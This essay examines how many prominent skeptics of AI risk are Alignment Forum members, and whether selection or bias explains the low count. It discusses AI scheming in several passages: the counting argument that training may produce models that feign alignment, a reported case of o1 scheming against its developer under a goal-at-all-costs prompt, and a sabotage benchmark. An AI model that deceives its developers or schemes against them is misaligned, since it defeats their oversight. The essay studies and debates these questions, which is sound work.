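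The Alignment Forum's front page suggests that viewpoint X is still well represented. In the second half of 2026, it displayed an essay on why anyone would reason in terms of expected utility and a post on what a theory of agents must do before researchers can align a superintelligence. Both would count under the same rule. A third post on the page, which argued that AI had already sped up Anthropic's research enough to cross a threshold in the company's safety policy, would not.

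The Forum now seems to publish much more of the machine learning work that Shah missed, but not necessarily more doubt about the danger. The sabotage benchmark and the analysis of score-seeking AIs both start from the worry that AI systems might work against their developers, and none of the nine summaries describes an argument that catastrophe is unlikely. The work on training data could encourage optimists, since it would be good news if models reliably learned to behave well from examples, but doing that research doesn't require optimism.

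Counting posts also leaves out comments. The LessWrong team wrote in *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* that most discussion of Forum posts is supposed to happen on LessWrong, so a member who has stopped writing Forum posts may still be arguing in the comments there.

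## How many prominent skeptics are members

Of twelve well-known skeptics of high AI risk, only Rohin Shah is publicly known to be a member of the Alignment Forum, and he counts as a skeptic only under a generous definition. Public information doesn't establish whether the other eleven are members.

There seems to be no public list of members or published count of the skeptics among them. The nearest thing to a count is one researcher's impression in 2019 that the Forum's users mostly shared viewpoint X, but that impression was about research outlook, and many of those users have never been members.

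Six of the twelve are inside optimists and six are outside critics. Someone else could reasonably pick a different dozen.

### What would prove membership

The Forum doesn't seem to publish an official list of members or label them on their public profiles, which would be the best proof of membership. In November 2025, Turner's Forum profile listed his job, email address, series of posts and some recent comments, but didn't indicate whether he was a member.

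The next best proof is a statement by the person or by an administrator. One LessWrong user confirmed his membership in 2019 by mentioning that the Forum had just approved him. A non-member could likewise use a screenshot, because the Forum shows non-members who want to submit something a message titled *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members of the AI Alignment Forum*, which opens with a statement that they are not full members. Both statements and screenshots can go out of date.

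Using a members-only power would also prove that someone is a member, but outsiders can rarely see this happen. Readers can't tell who promoted a LessWrong post to the Forum, and a post that a member published directly looks much like one that an administrator accepted from the review queue. This proof is therefore available mainly when an administrator names the people who have the power.

A Forum post, profile or karma score does not by itself prove that someone is a member. Peter Hase was already listed as a co-author of a Forum post when he complained, in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, that he had been refused membership. A Forum web address is not reliable evidence either. *A map of LWers*, a LessWrong post that helps users find others who live nearby, opens at a Forum address under the Forum's heading, although it has nothing to do with alignment.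 The two sites share a database, so presumably either one can display the other's posts.

The same database might offer a way to check. LessWrong lets anyone query it, and *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* explains how:

1. Choose the kind of record to look up, such as a post, a comment or a user.
2. Identify the one you want.
3. List the fields you would like to see. If you leave out the list, the server returns all of them.

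If membership is a public field, someone could settle all twelve cases in a few minutes. The tutorial doesn't mention such a field, but about seven years after publishing it, its writer acknowledged that much had changed. Getting a complete list of members would be harder than looking up names, because users can only filter the data in ways the site's programmers have set up.

### Inside optimists

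#### Rohin Shah

Shah was on the administrator's 2019 list of people who could promote posts, which ordinary members couldn't do at the time. There is no sign that he has lost his membership since, but the list only proves that he was a member in 2019.

His best-known estimate comes from a December 2019 interview, in which he put the chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention at about 90 percent. He expected AI to develop fairly gradually and researchers to correct safety problems as they came up.

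That leaves roughly a 10 percent chance of things going wrong if nobody makes an extra effort. Shah has made a career of that effort, so he evidently doesn't consider the risk negligible. He is a skeptic if the term covers anyone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely but worth working to prevent, but not if it requires thinking the risk is too small to be a leading concern. The estimate is also old, made before chatbots became widespread. His more recent defense of Google DeepMind's approach to safety is consistent with moderate optimism but doesn't replace the estimate.

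#### Alex Turner

Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, has disputed several standard arguments for AI risk while continuing to work on alignment. In his 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he wrote that the field is "partially founded on fundamentally confused ideas". This worried him because activists and researchers were lobbying in Washington, and he thought some of their proposals depended on unsound arguments.

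Turner disputes the idea that training selects whichever goal earns the most reward. He cites an experiment with a neural network that moves a simulated mouse through a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. The trained mouse did not reliably go to either the cheese or the corner. If training had selected the goal that earned the most reward, the mouse should always have gone to the cheese. Turner concluded that the network had learned several goals, whose strength varied with the situation.

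This is a problem for arguments that assume training will produce a single-minded maximizer. But the network was tiny, and a much more capable system with several competing goals could still do a lot of damage.

Turner also objected to the demand for perfection that Shah included in viewpoint X. Another researcher had written that developers would need to solve the core challenges of alignment "fully, perfectly" before AI became capable enough to undermine their control. Turner didn't see why, and he suspected that many people reason carefully about today's AI but fall back on untested ideas from LessWrong's early days when they turn to the "real" problem. He called getting good motivations into a model "extremely tractable".

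Turner still has some concerns about AI. He was quite worried at first when the safety nonprofit Apollo Research reported that OpenAI's o1 model had schemed against its developer's wishes. He became much less worried when he learned that the prompt included an instruction to achieve the goal at all cost. He added that he was already concerned about people simply telling AIs to seek power.

Turner's views may also have changed. In about 2025 he apparently linked to an "update towards expecting reward-seeking", which would be a step toward a position he had spent years criticizing. He can therefore be counted as a skeptic under the broad definition only with some hesitation, because he has mostly argued that other people's reasons for pessimism are bad, not that catastrophe is unlikely.

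Turner is very probably a member. His profile includes an advertisement for a mentorship program and several half-finished technical ideas, which an administrator would have had little reason to promote. But he could have published these without being a member if someone had once promoted his page of notes. LessWrong stores short notes like these as comments under one of the author's own posts, and authors can comment freely under their own promoted posts.

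#### Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose

With their estimate of about a 1 percent risk of extinction, Pope and Belrose fit the strict definition almost exactly.

Their best-known argument is that AI systems are "white boxes", and Pope has complained that a critic completely misunderstood it. He meant that the training algorithm has access to every parameter and can calculate how to adjust each one, which gives developers more control than they would have if they could only reward or punish behavior from outside. He did not mean that researchers understand what happens inside a neural network, and the algorithm works even for someone who doesn't.

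Pope also rejects the comparison between AI training and evolution. Pessimists often argue that evolution selected people for having children, yet people invented contraception, so training might also produce minds with goals their makers never intended. Pope thinks the two processes differ in many specific ways that predictably lead to different results.

The white-box argument explains why training is such a powerful tool, but it is less reassuring about an AI that behaves well only because it expects to be watched. Training adjusts a model's parameters according to its scores, and a deceptive model that gives the same answers as an honest one gets the same scores.

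Membership is unknown for both, since a member could have promoted Belrose's comment on Steven Byrnes's response from LessWrong.

#### Matthew Barnett

Barnett made the most recent statement of the six, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). The three run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human labor, so they have a commercial interest in people believing that the danger is overstated. They were responding to critics of their work who say it will destroy the world, and they complained that there is no standard argument to answer and no single text that unites the AI safety community.

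One reader objected that Barnett and colleagues seemed willing to accept only empirical evidence. This is probably the main point of disagreement. Someone who insists on direct evidence will always find too little of it for a prediction about systems that don't exist yet, even though the prediction might be true. But Barnett and colleagues also have a fair point, because a theory that fits every observation before the disaster it predicts gives people little reason to believe the disaster will happen.

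Barnett probably meets the strict definition, since he could hardly do this work if he thought the critics were even roughly right. His membership status is unknown. The essay first appeared on Mechanize's website, and someone else copied it to the Effective Altruism Forum because they liked it. Someone could also copy it to LessWrong, and it could then be promoted to the Alignment Forum, without any of the three being involved.

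#### Boaz Barak

Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked on alignment at OpenAI, is the least clear case. In 2022 he and Ben Edelman argued that AI would change the world but was unlikely to take it over by planning better than everyone else. He has also written that safety won't take care of itself, so he is a skeptic in the broad sense at most. There seems to be no public proof of whether he is a member.

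### Outside critics

None of the six outside critics is a confirmed member, and none seems to have denied being one. Outsiders can't distinguish someone who accepted an invitation but never posted from someone who was never invited, so the fact that these critics argue elsewhere doesn't show that they aren't members.

The economist Robin Hanson has by far the closest ties to LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky published many of his early essays on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared, and the two debated there in 2008 whether a single AI project could suddenly improve itself enough to take over. Hanson thought this very unlikely and was still arguing against it in 2023. He knows the alignment literature well enough that it is a little unfair to call him an outsider.

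The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued at a 2023 public debate in Toronto that AI does not pose an existential threat. LeCun has since dismissed the idea of such a threat much more bluntly.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published a long essay in 2025 that treats AI as a "normal technology", closer to electricity than to a new species. They expect it to spread slowly through the economy, leaving people time to keep control. They consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk and would rather make society resilient to many kinds of harm.

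Gary Marcus is a less clear example of a skeptic. He is best known for arguing that language models are unreliable and further from general intelligence than their makers claim. That is a reason to expect dangerous AI to arrive later, but it doesn't show that such AI would be safe. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. He has said he thinks extinction is unlikely, so he counts as a skeptic only under the broad definition.

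### The result by name

Everyone who meets the strict definition also meets the broad one. Words in quotation marks are the person's own.

| Person | Stated view | Date | Definition | Member | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah | About 90% likely that AI is safe without extra intervention | 2019 | Broad | Confirmed | An administrator listed him among those who could promote posts |
| Alex Turner | Getting good motivations into a model is "extremely tractable" | About 2024 | Broad | Unknown, very probably yes | Suggestive profile only |
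| Quintin Pope | "Evolution analogies are bad" | 2023 or later | Strict | Unknown | None |
| Nora Belrose | "the counting argument fails" | 2024 or later | Strict | Unknown | A Forum comment, which proves nothing |
| Matthew Barnett | Predictions of doom are "unfalsifiable stories" | 2025 | Strict, probably | Unknown | None |
| Boaz Barak | AI is unlikely to take over by out-planning people | 2022 | Broad | Unknown | None |
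| Robin Hanson | A sudden takeover by one AI is very unlikely | 2023 | Strict | Unknown | None |
| Yann LeCun | AI is not an existential threat | 2023 | Strict | Unknown | None |
| Melanie Mitchell | AI is not an existential threat | 2023 | Strict | Unknown | None |
| Arvind Narayanan | AI is a "normal technology" | 2025 | Strict | Unknown | None |
| Sayash Kapoor | AI is a "normal technology" | 2025 | Strict | Unknown | None |
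| Gary Marcus | Extinction is unlikely, but AI needs firm regulation | 2023 | Broad | Unknown | None |

Only three of the twelve statements are from 2025. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, and some of these people may have changed their minds in either direction.

### Skeptical work on the Forum

Four of the twelve have apparently had skeptical work on the Forum: Shah, Turner, Belrose and Pope. All four are inside optimists.

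Shah's came first. In his Value Learning series, he argued that an AI can make consistent choices without pursuing a goal in any worrying sense, which challenges one traditional reason for expecting advanced AI to seek power. As a member, he could publish the series directly on the Forum. The team later recommended it in its FAQ as one of four introductions to the field.

Turner's essay began as a memo for a retreat. The LessWrong (Curated & Popular) podcast version, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, has a label describing the essay as a crosspost from the Alignment Forum. Turner may have published it there himself, but the label may also appear on LessWrong posts that someone has promoted to the Forum. If so, we can't tell from the label how the essay got there.

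A draft by Belrose and Pope had inspired Turner's memo. They published the finished essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, on their blog, AI Optimists, and on LessWrong in 2024. The Alignment Forum also displays readers' replies to the essay. Since the Forum normally shows only comments that belong to the Forum, the essay was probably promoted to it or posted there directly.

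#### The argument over counting

The essay is about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to pursue its own. The argument they attack, from a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, runs roughly as follows:

1. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because almost any goal gives it a reason to behave well during training.
2. An AI that isn't a schemer must have one of a much narrower set of goals.
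3. There are therefore many more possible schemers than non-schemers.
4. So training is more likely to produce a schemer, unless there is some reason to expect otherwise.

Step 4 depends on treating the possibilities as about equally likely, which philosophers call the principle of indifference. Belrose and Pope reject it.

Suppose there are 999 possible schemers and one honest AI that would all do equally well in training. If each is equally likely, the chance of getting the honest one is 0.1 percent. But if training is 10,000 times as likely to produce the honest AI as any particular schemer, the chance is 10,000 in 10,999, or about 91 percent. The count is the same in both cases, so we can't work out the probability from it without also knowing what training favors.

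The example challenges optimists too, because they also need evidence that training favors honesty. Belrose and Pope's argument, if it works, removes a reason to expect schemers but gives no reason to expect honest systems.

Belrose explained that some readers might want to keep a restricted form of indifference. She thought the most plausible way to do so was to assume that goals are real, distinct things inside an AI, and not just a convenient way to describe its behavior. The essay therefore also argues against that assumption, though readers who already reject indifference can skip that part.

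Pessimists on the Forum took the essay seriously. One reader objected that researchers such as Evan Hubinger, who is closely associated with the argument, don't endorse the version the essay refuted. Another said the essay didn't cover all the main reasons to expect scheming, but called it valuable. This reader said it would be very good news if every argument for scheming turned out to be wrong, and that this would change their overall estimate of the risk.

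Others disliked the title. Belrose wasn't persuaded by a complaint that it overstated the conclusion, and thought critics were holding the essay to a standard they didn't apply elsewhere. But "no evidence" is a strong phrase, and someone who read only the title would probably think the essay proved more than it does.

Skeptical arguments can also reach the Forum through people who aren't known as skeptics. The Forum's site has a long collection of counterarguments to the case for AI risk, which a later reviewer still considered one of the clearest resources of its kind.

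### How the answer changes with the definition

Eight of the twelve meet the strict definition. None of the eight is a confirmed member, so between 0 and 8 of them are members. All twelve meet the broad definition, and one is a confirmed member, so the range is 1 to 12. If Turner is also a member, as seems very likely, the range is 2 to 12.

| Definition | People | Confirmed members | Unknown | Range |
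|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: the risk is too small to be a leading concern | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0–8 |
| Broad: catastrophe is unlikely but worth working on | 12 | 1 | 11 | 1–12 |

The upper ends of the ranges depend mostly on how many names are on the list. Adding Barnett's two co-authors would widen the strict range to 0–10 without adding any information about the Forum.

The lower ends depend on what "unlikely" means. When Belrose and Pope called themselves optimists, LessWrong users argued about whether the field was as pessimistic as the name implied, and one participant collected public estimates to show that it wasn't. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, had put the total risk at about 10 to 20 percent in December 2022, and the blogger Scott Alexander had settled on about 33 percent in March 2023.

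If "unlikely" means less than 50 percent, Christiano and Alexander both belong on the list, and the broad range becomes 1–14. But Christiano considered his figure "high enough to obsess over", and few people would call him a skeptic. A cutoff of 10 percent would be a more sensible way to exclude both men. However, Shah would then be exactly at the cutoff, and if he were excluded, there would be no confirmed skeptics under either definition.

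Another participant in that argument suggested separating how likely people think a catastrophe is, how bad they think it would be and how motivated they are to prevent it. Belrose and Pope think extinction would be terrible but is improbable, and they work on alignment anyway. A person's job is therefore a poor guide to which definition they meet. Shah and Belrose have both spent years on AI safety, although his 2019 estimate of the danger was about ten times hers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since his was for a world with no additional effort to prevent it.

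## What the number of skeptic members can and cannot show

Suppose the Alignment Forum's team published a membership list with 75 names, one of them a skeptic's. We would then know how many members are skeptics, for which we now have only a lower bound, but not why there are so few. The administrators might be turning skeptics away, or hardly any skeptics might do the kind of work the Forum publishes.

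### Five explanations for a low count

More than one of these explanations could be true at once.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is the main cause |
|---|---|
| Few skeptics do alignment research | Skeptics are just as scarce at other alignment venues, and the few who exist become members as often as anyone else |
| Skeptics who do it aren't interested in the Forum | They publish elsewhere, rarely post on LessWrong and sometimes decline invitations |
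| Members find their work unpersuasive | Members promote skeptical arguments less often, but treat skeptics' purely technical work like anyone else's |
| Administrators refuse them for their views | Known skeptics do worse even when their work has nothing to do with the size of the risk |
| Skeptics join and then leave | They get in at the normal rate but go quiet sooner than other members |

Skeptics leaving the forum is a poor explanation for a short list of skeptic members, because there is no sign that people lose their membership when they stop writing. Their leaving would mostly reduce the number of skeptics that readers come across.

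Lack of interest is a more plausible explanation. A LessWrong user called 1a3orn suggested a reason for it in a comment on *Hashing out long standing disagreements seems low value*, a post by a MIRI researcher. 1a3orn argued that a machine learning engineer who looks at alignment from a distance has little reason to engage. The engineer sees a field that has argued about the basics for years and will carry on however well anyone criticizes one part of it, and sees that many of its theories have produced hardly any concrete predictions that differ from what people already expected. 1a3orn also thought these features were fairly strong evidence that something was wrong with how the field reasons.

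One commenter disputed the last of the three features, saying that MIRI would "throw a party and close up shop" if given a good enough argument that advanced AI would have human-friendly values by default. Another doubted that, since AI could be dangerous for other reasons.

The post supports 1a3orn on the first feature. The MIRI researcher had spent very roughly 200 hours trying to reach agreement with five people whose views were far from MIRI's, about half of it with Paul Christiano, and had stopped thinking it was worth the time. An engineer could reasonably conclude that a few comments on the Forum wouldn't do better. But the researcher still recommended writing arguments down, because they can persuade bystanders even when they don't persuade the opponent. If so, the Forum's undecided readers lose the most when skeptics stay away.

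Field suggests that much skepticism comes from not knowing the alignment literature. Of the experts who knew "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. The causation may also run the other way, since people who think a danger is overstated have less reason to read about it. Field had respondents read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology, and their opinions barely changed. A five-minute reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that skeptics would change their minds if they heard the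 arguments.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 75 members and 5 percent of the qualified candidates are skeptics. If the team ignores opinions about risk, we should expect 75 × 0.05 = 3.75 skeptics among the members.

The binomial formula gives the chance of getting exactly *k* skeptics among *n* members when each has probability *p* of being one:

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

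For one skeptic or none, we need only two terms:

$$P(0) + P(1) = 0.95^{75} + 75 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{74} \approx 0.021 + 0.084 \approx 0.11$$

So a perfectly fair process would produce one skeptic or none about 11 percent of the time.

Now suppose the team is half as likely to choose a skeptic as an equally qualified non-skeptic. The skeptics' share of new members falls to 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.95), or about 2.6 percent, and the chance that at most one new member is a skeptic rises to about 42 percent. If the pool were known to be 5 percent skeptics, finding exactly one among the new members would be moderate evidence of bias, because that result is about four times as likely with the bias as without it.

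But nobody knows what share of candidates are skeptics. If only 2 percent are, a fair process would admit one skeptic or none about 56 percent of the time.

| Skeptics among candidates | Selection | Skeptics expected among 75 | Chance of one or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Neutral | 3.8 | 11% |
| 5% | Skeptics half as likely | 1.9 | 42% |
| 2% | Neutral | 1.5 | 56% |
| 2% | Skeptics half as likely | 0.8 | 82% |

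A fair process with a small pool is therefore more likely to produce the low count than a biased process with the larger pool. The count still slightly favors bias. If we give all four rows the same probability and then learn that there is at most one skeptic, the probability of bias rises from 50 to about 65 percent. The probability of the small pool rises further, to about 72 percent, so the count is stronger evidence for a small pool than for bias.

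The formula also assumes that each invitation is independent of the others, but the team has invited people from particular events and organizations, and colleagues often think alike. Such clusters make very low and very high counts more common under fair selection, so the 11 percent figure is probably too low.

### How many candidates are skeptics

The best evidence about the pool is an old survey. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. Forty-four replied (Bensinger 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*).

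Bensinger had earlier predicted that at least 80 percent of the safety researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would assign a probability above 10 percent to a very similar claim. Only 11 of the 19 researchers who named one of these employers gave a probability that high, including 10 of the 15 technical researchers. Nobody named DeepMind. The Forum's team lists the same five organizations as places where its members work, so these 15 people are about the closest we can get to a sample of likely candidates for membership, though the sample is tiny.

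The result depends heavily on the cutoff for counting someone as a skeptic. If a skeptic is anyone who puts the risk at 10 percent or below, a third of the technical researchers qualify. Neutral selection from that pool should produce about 25 skeptics among 75 members, and the chance of one or none is practically zero. If the cutoff is 2 percent, only one of the answers that Bensinger quotes qualifies. If that was the only such answer among the 44, about 2.3 percent of the pool are skeptics, and the chance of one or none among the 75 members is 49 percent.

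We therefore have to use the same definition of "skeptic" for members and candidates. Many members may put the risk at 8 percent and never have said so. A critic who counts only outspoken skeptics among the members, but counts every candidate who puts the risk below 10 percent, will find a large shortfall even if the team is fair.

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (AE Studio, 2024) reports on a larger survey, in which roughly two-thirds of about 125 alignment researchers supported pausing or slowing AI development. But AE Studio recruited almost all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so a skeptic who had given up on those sites would probably never have seen the survey. If we used it to estimate the pool, we would leave out some of the people we suspect the community of driving away.

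The survey is more useful as evidence that alignment researchers misjudge each other's views. They generally didn't expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They also wrongly predicted that most of the field would see safety research as incompatible with work on making AI more capable. Bensinger similarly overestimated how many of his colleagues would be above 10 percent, although he thought the field had partly changed since his prediction. If people inside the field overestimate how much it agrees, a skeptic outside it could easily do the same and stay away as a result.

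### How courts have handled the same problem

American courts have faced this problem in hiring cases. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the federal government accused a school district near St. Louis of discriminating against Black teachers. According to the Supreme Court, 1.4 percent of the district's teachers were Black in one school year and 1.8 percent in the next, compared with 15.4 percent of teachers in the city and county of St. Louis.

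The trial court had compared the district's Black teachers with its Black pupils, which the appeals court called irrelevant. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the proper comparison was with qualified teachers in the relevant labor market. But it held that the appeals court should have sent the case back to settle which area that market covered, and to let the district respond with figures on the applicants it had hired since becoming subject to the law. Justice White joined the decision but wrote in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977) that he was uneasy that the Court had paid so little attention to who had applied. *What Happened in Hazelwood*, a later article on the case, points out that the Court also discussed a binomial test like the one above.

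Most AI researchers have never done the work that Alignment Forum membership requires, so they are not a good comparison group for the Forum's members. A count of today's members also mixes recent decisions with invitations from 2018, when the team was bringing in people from MIRI's old forum. The list could therefore be lopsided even if the administrators are fair now.

The comparison is imperfect because a teacher's race has nothing to do with how well she teaches, while a researcher's opinion about AI risk is sometimes the conclusion of the work that the administrators have to judge. If they think the argument for that opinion is bad, they can reject the work without being prejudiced.

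*Estimating the demographic mix* (Gastwirth, 1981) describes two standard ways to look for discrimination. One compares the success rates of minority and majority applicants, and the other compares the employer's workforce with the surrounding labor force. The two can give conflicting results, and could easily do so on the Forum. If only three skeptics ever sought membership and one got in, skeptics would have a high success rate and still be almost absent from the member list.

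### What a few admitted skeptics prove

Defenders of the Forum can make the opposite mistake by pointing to a skeptic who got in. Shah's membership does disprove the claim that the Forum admits no one who thinks catastrophe is unlikely. In the Alignment Newsletter's *Why AI risk might be solved*, he wrote that he and three other researchers interviewed about their optimism were "relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk".

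He is a weaker example of how the team treats a known skeptic who wants to join, because he gave his 90 percent estimate after the team had already admitted him.

The Forum could also have several skeptic members and still hold skeptics to a higher bar. Suppose the team invites the best 20 of every 100 non-skeptics but only the best 5 of every 100 equally good skeptics. If the pool had 200 skeptics, ten would become members. The Forum would then look open, even though a skeptic's chance of getting in was a quarter of a non-skeptic's.

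If skeptics had to meet a higher standard to join, however, the weakest skeptic on the list should have had a stronger record when they joined than the weakest non-skeptic. Nobody seems to have checked this, and there is only one confirmed skeptic, which is too few to test it.

### Whether a worried membership needs explaining

The best defense of a low count is that we should expect few skeptics on a forum whose founders set out to prevent an AI catastrophe, because people who think one very unlikely will usually choose another subject. Similarly, most people who study earthquakes think earthquakes matter, and we don't take that as evidence that seismology shuts out those who disagree.

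Groups can become lopsided without anyone screening their members. Only four of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's sample called themselves conservatives, though membership of the field doesn't depend on how people vote. AE Studio still thought the imbalance could cause problems like those in academia, especially as the field does more policy work.

Skeptics have a strong counterargument: a field formed this way can't cite its own agreement as independent evidence. Suppose 95 percent of members would be worried whether or not the risk was real, because worry brought them to the subject. We would then learn nothing about the risk from finding that 95 percent are worried.

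Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They point out that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that colleagues keep reinforcing this belief. Anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably fear it will do great harm. They call the safety community "a bit insular" and think a high estimate of doom has become a way to signal commitment within it. Professional forecasters are not a neutral check either, because their community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI.

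The comparison with seismology is weakest here because seismologists can find out when they are wrong about an earthquake. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about elections, where people would notice after a few votes if a community of forecasters always favored incumbents. Nobody can score predictions of human extinction that way. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among forecasters with excellent track records. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other, but few people changed their minds.

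Even if selection explains why members hold a belief, the belief may still be true. A commenter on *Hashing out long standing disagreements seems low value* imagined a world with 50 pieces of evidence for doom and 500 against, in which LessWrong had found 25 of those for and 5 of those against. Its readers would see evidence five to one in favor of doom, when the full evidence was ten to one against. Someone replied that it is also much easier to find arguments that the Earth is round than arguments that it is flat. We would expect a lopsided collection of arguments from a biased search, but also from a fair search on a question where most of the evidence favors one side.

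Selection affects skeptics too. The same commenter admitted that people who build AI have a huge incentive to believe it isn't an existential risk. So counting opinions among machine learning engineers instead of people in the alignment field wouldn't give an independent measure either.

Both arguments seem right to me. It is normal for the Forum to have few skeptics, and for the same reason a policymaker shouldn't treat its members' agreement as many independent judgments. The strength of their arguments doesn't depend on how many members make them.

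### Data that would separate the explanations

The most informative comparison would be between people with similar records of promoted work who differ in their views. The team, or researchers working with it, could do it like this:

1. List every non-member who had, say, at least ten posts or comments promoted to the Forum in a given period.
2. Have raters who don't know who became a member sort these people into skeptics and non-skeptics, using only what each had published by then.
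3. Match skeptics with non-skeptics who had similar numbers of promoted pieces, similar Forum karma and similar research topics.
4. Compare how many in each group the team invited over the next two years, and how many accepted.

If the team invited skeptics as often as others but skeptics declined more often, lack of interest would better explain a low number of skeptic members. If the team invited skeptics less often than other people with similar records, it would need to explain why.

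The comparison of invitation rates could still miss a bias in which work gets promoted. If members promote skeptics' work less readily, a skeptic with ten promoted pieces has probably written better ones than a non-skeptic with ten. Skeptics would then need better work to be invited at the same rate.

Decisions from the review queue would help with this. The AI Alignment Forum promises to explain every rejection, so its team should have a record of each submission, the decision and the reasons for it. Raters could classify each submission by its stance on risk and score its quality without seeing the decision. The data would omit skeptics who don't submit anything, but their absence would be informative if they were publishing alignment research elsewhere.

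Outsiders could do part of this without the team's help. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, an administrator compared LessWrong to "a public moderation queue" for the Forum. Anyone can collect the comments that non-members leave on the LessWrong copies of Forum posts and see which ones also appear on the Forum. The results would need careful reading, since skeptical comments could reach the Forum more often than others simply because members want to argue with them.

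The biggest obstacle is probably the small number of people. Suppose 20 skeptics had the required record, and the team invited 20 percent of comparable non-skeptics. If skeptics were invited at the same rate, we would expect four invitations, but there would be two or fewer about 21 percent of the time by chance. To detect a halved invitation rate reliably, we would need roughly 200 people in each group, and the Forum may never have had 200 skeptics among its authors. There should be more queue decisions than people, since one person can submit many times, but submissions by the same author aren't fully independent.

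None of these comparisons would easily distinguish an administrator who honestly finds a skeptic's argument weak from one who dislikes its conclusion. An experiment might distinguish them. Members who agreed to take part could rate technical papers unrelated to the size of the risk. Some would see a paper with an author's note calling the risk overstated, and others would see the same paper with a note calling it grave. If the first group gave lower ratings, the quality of the work couldn't be the reason.
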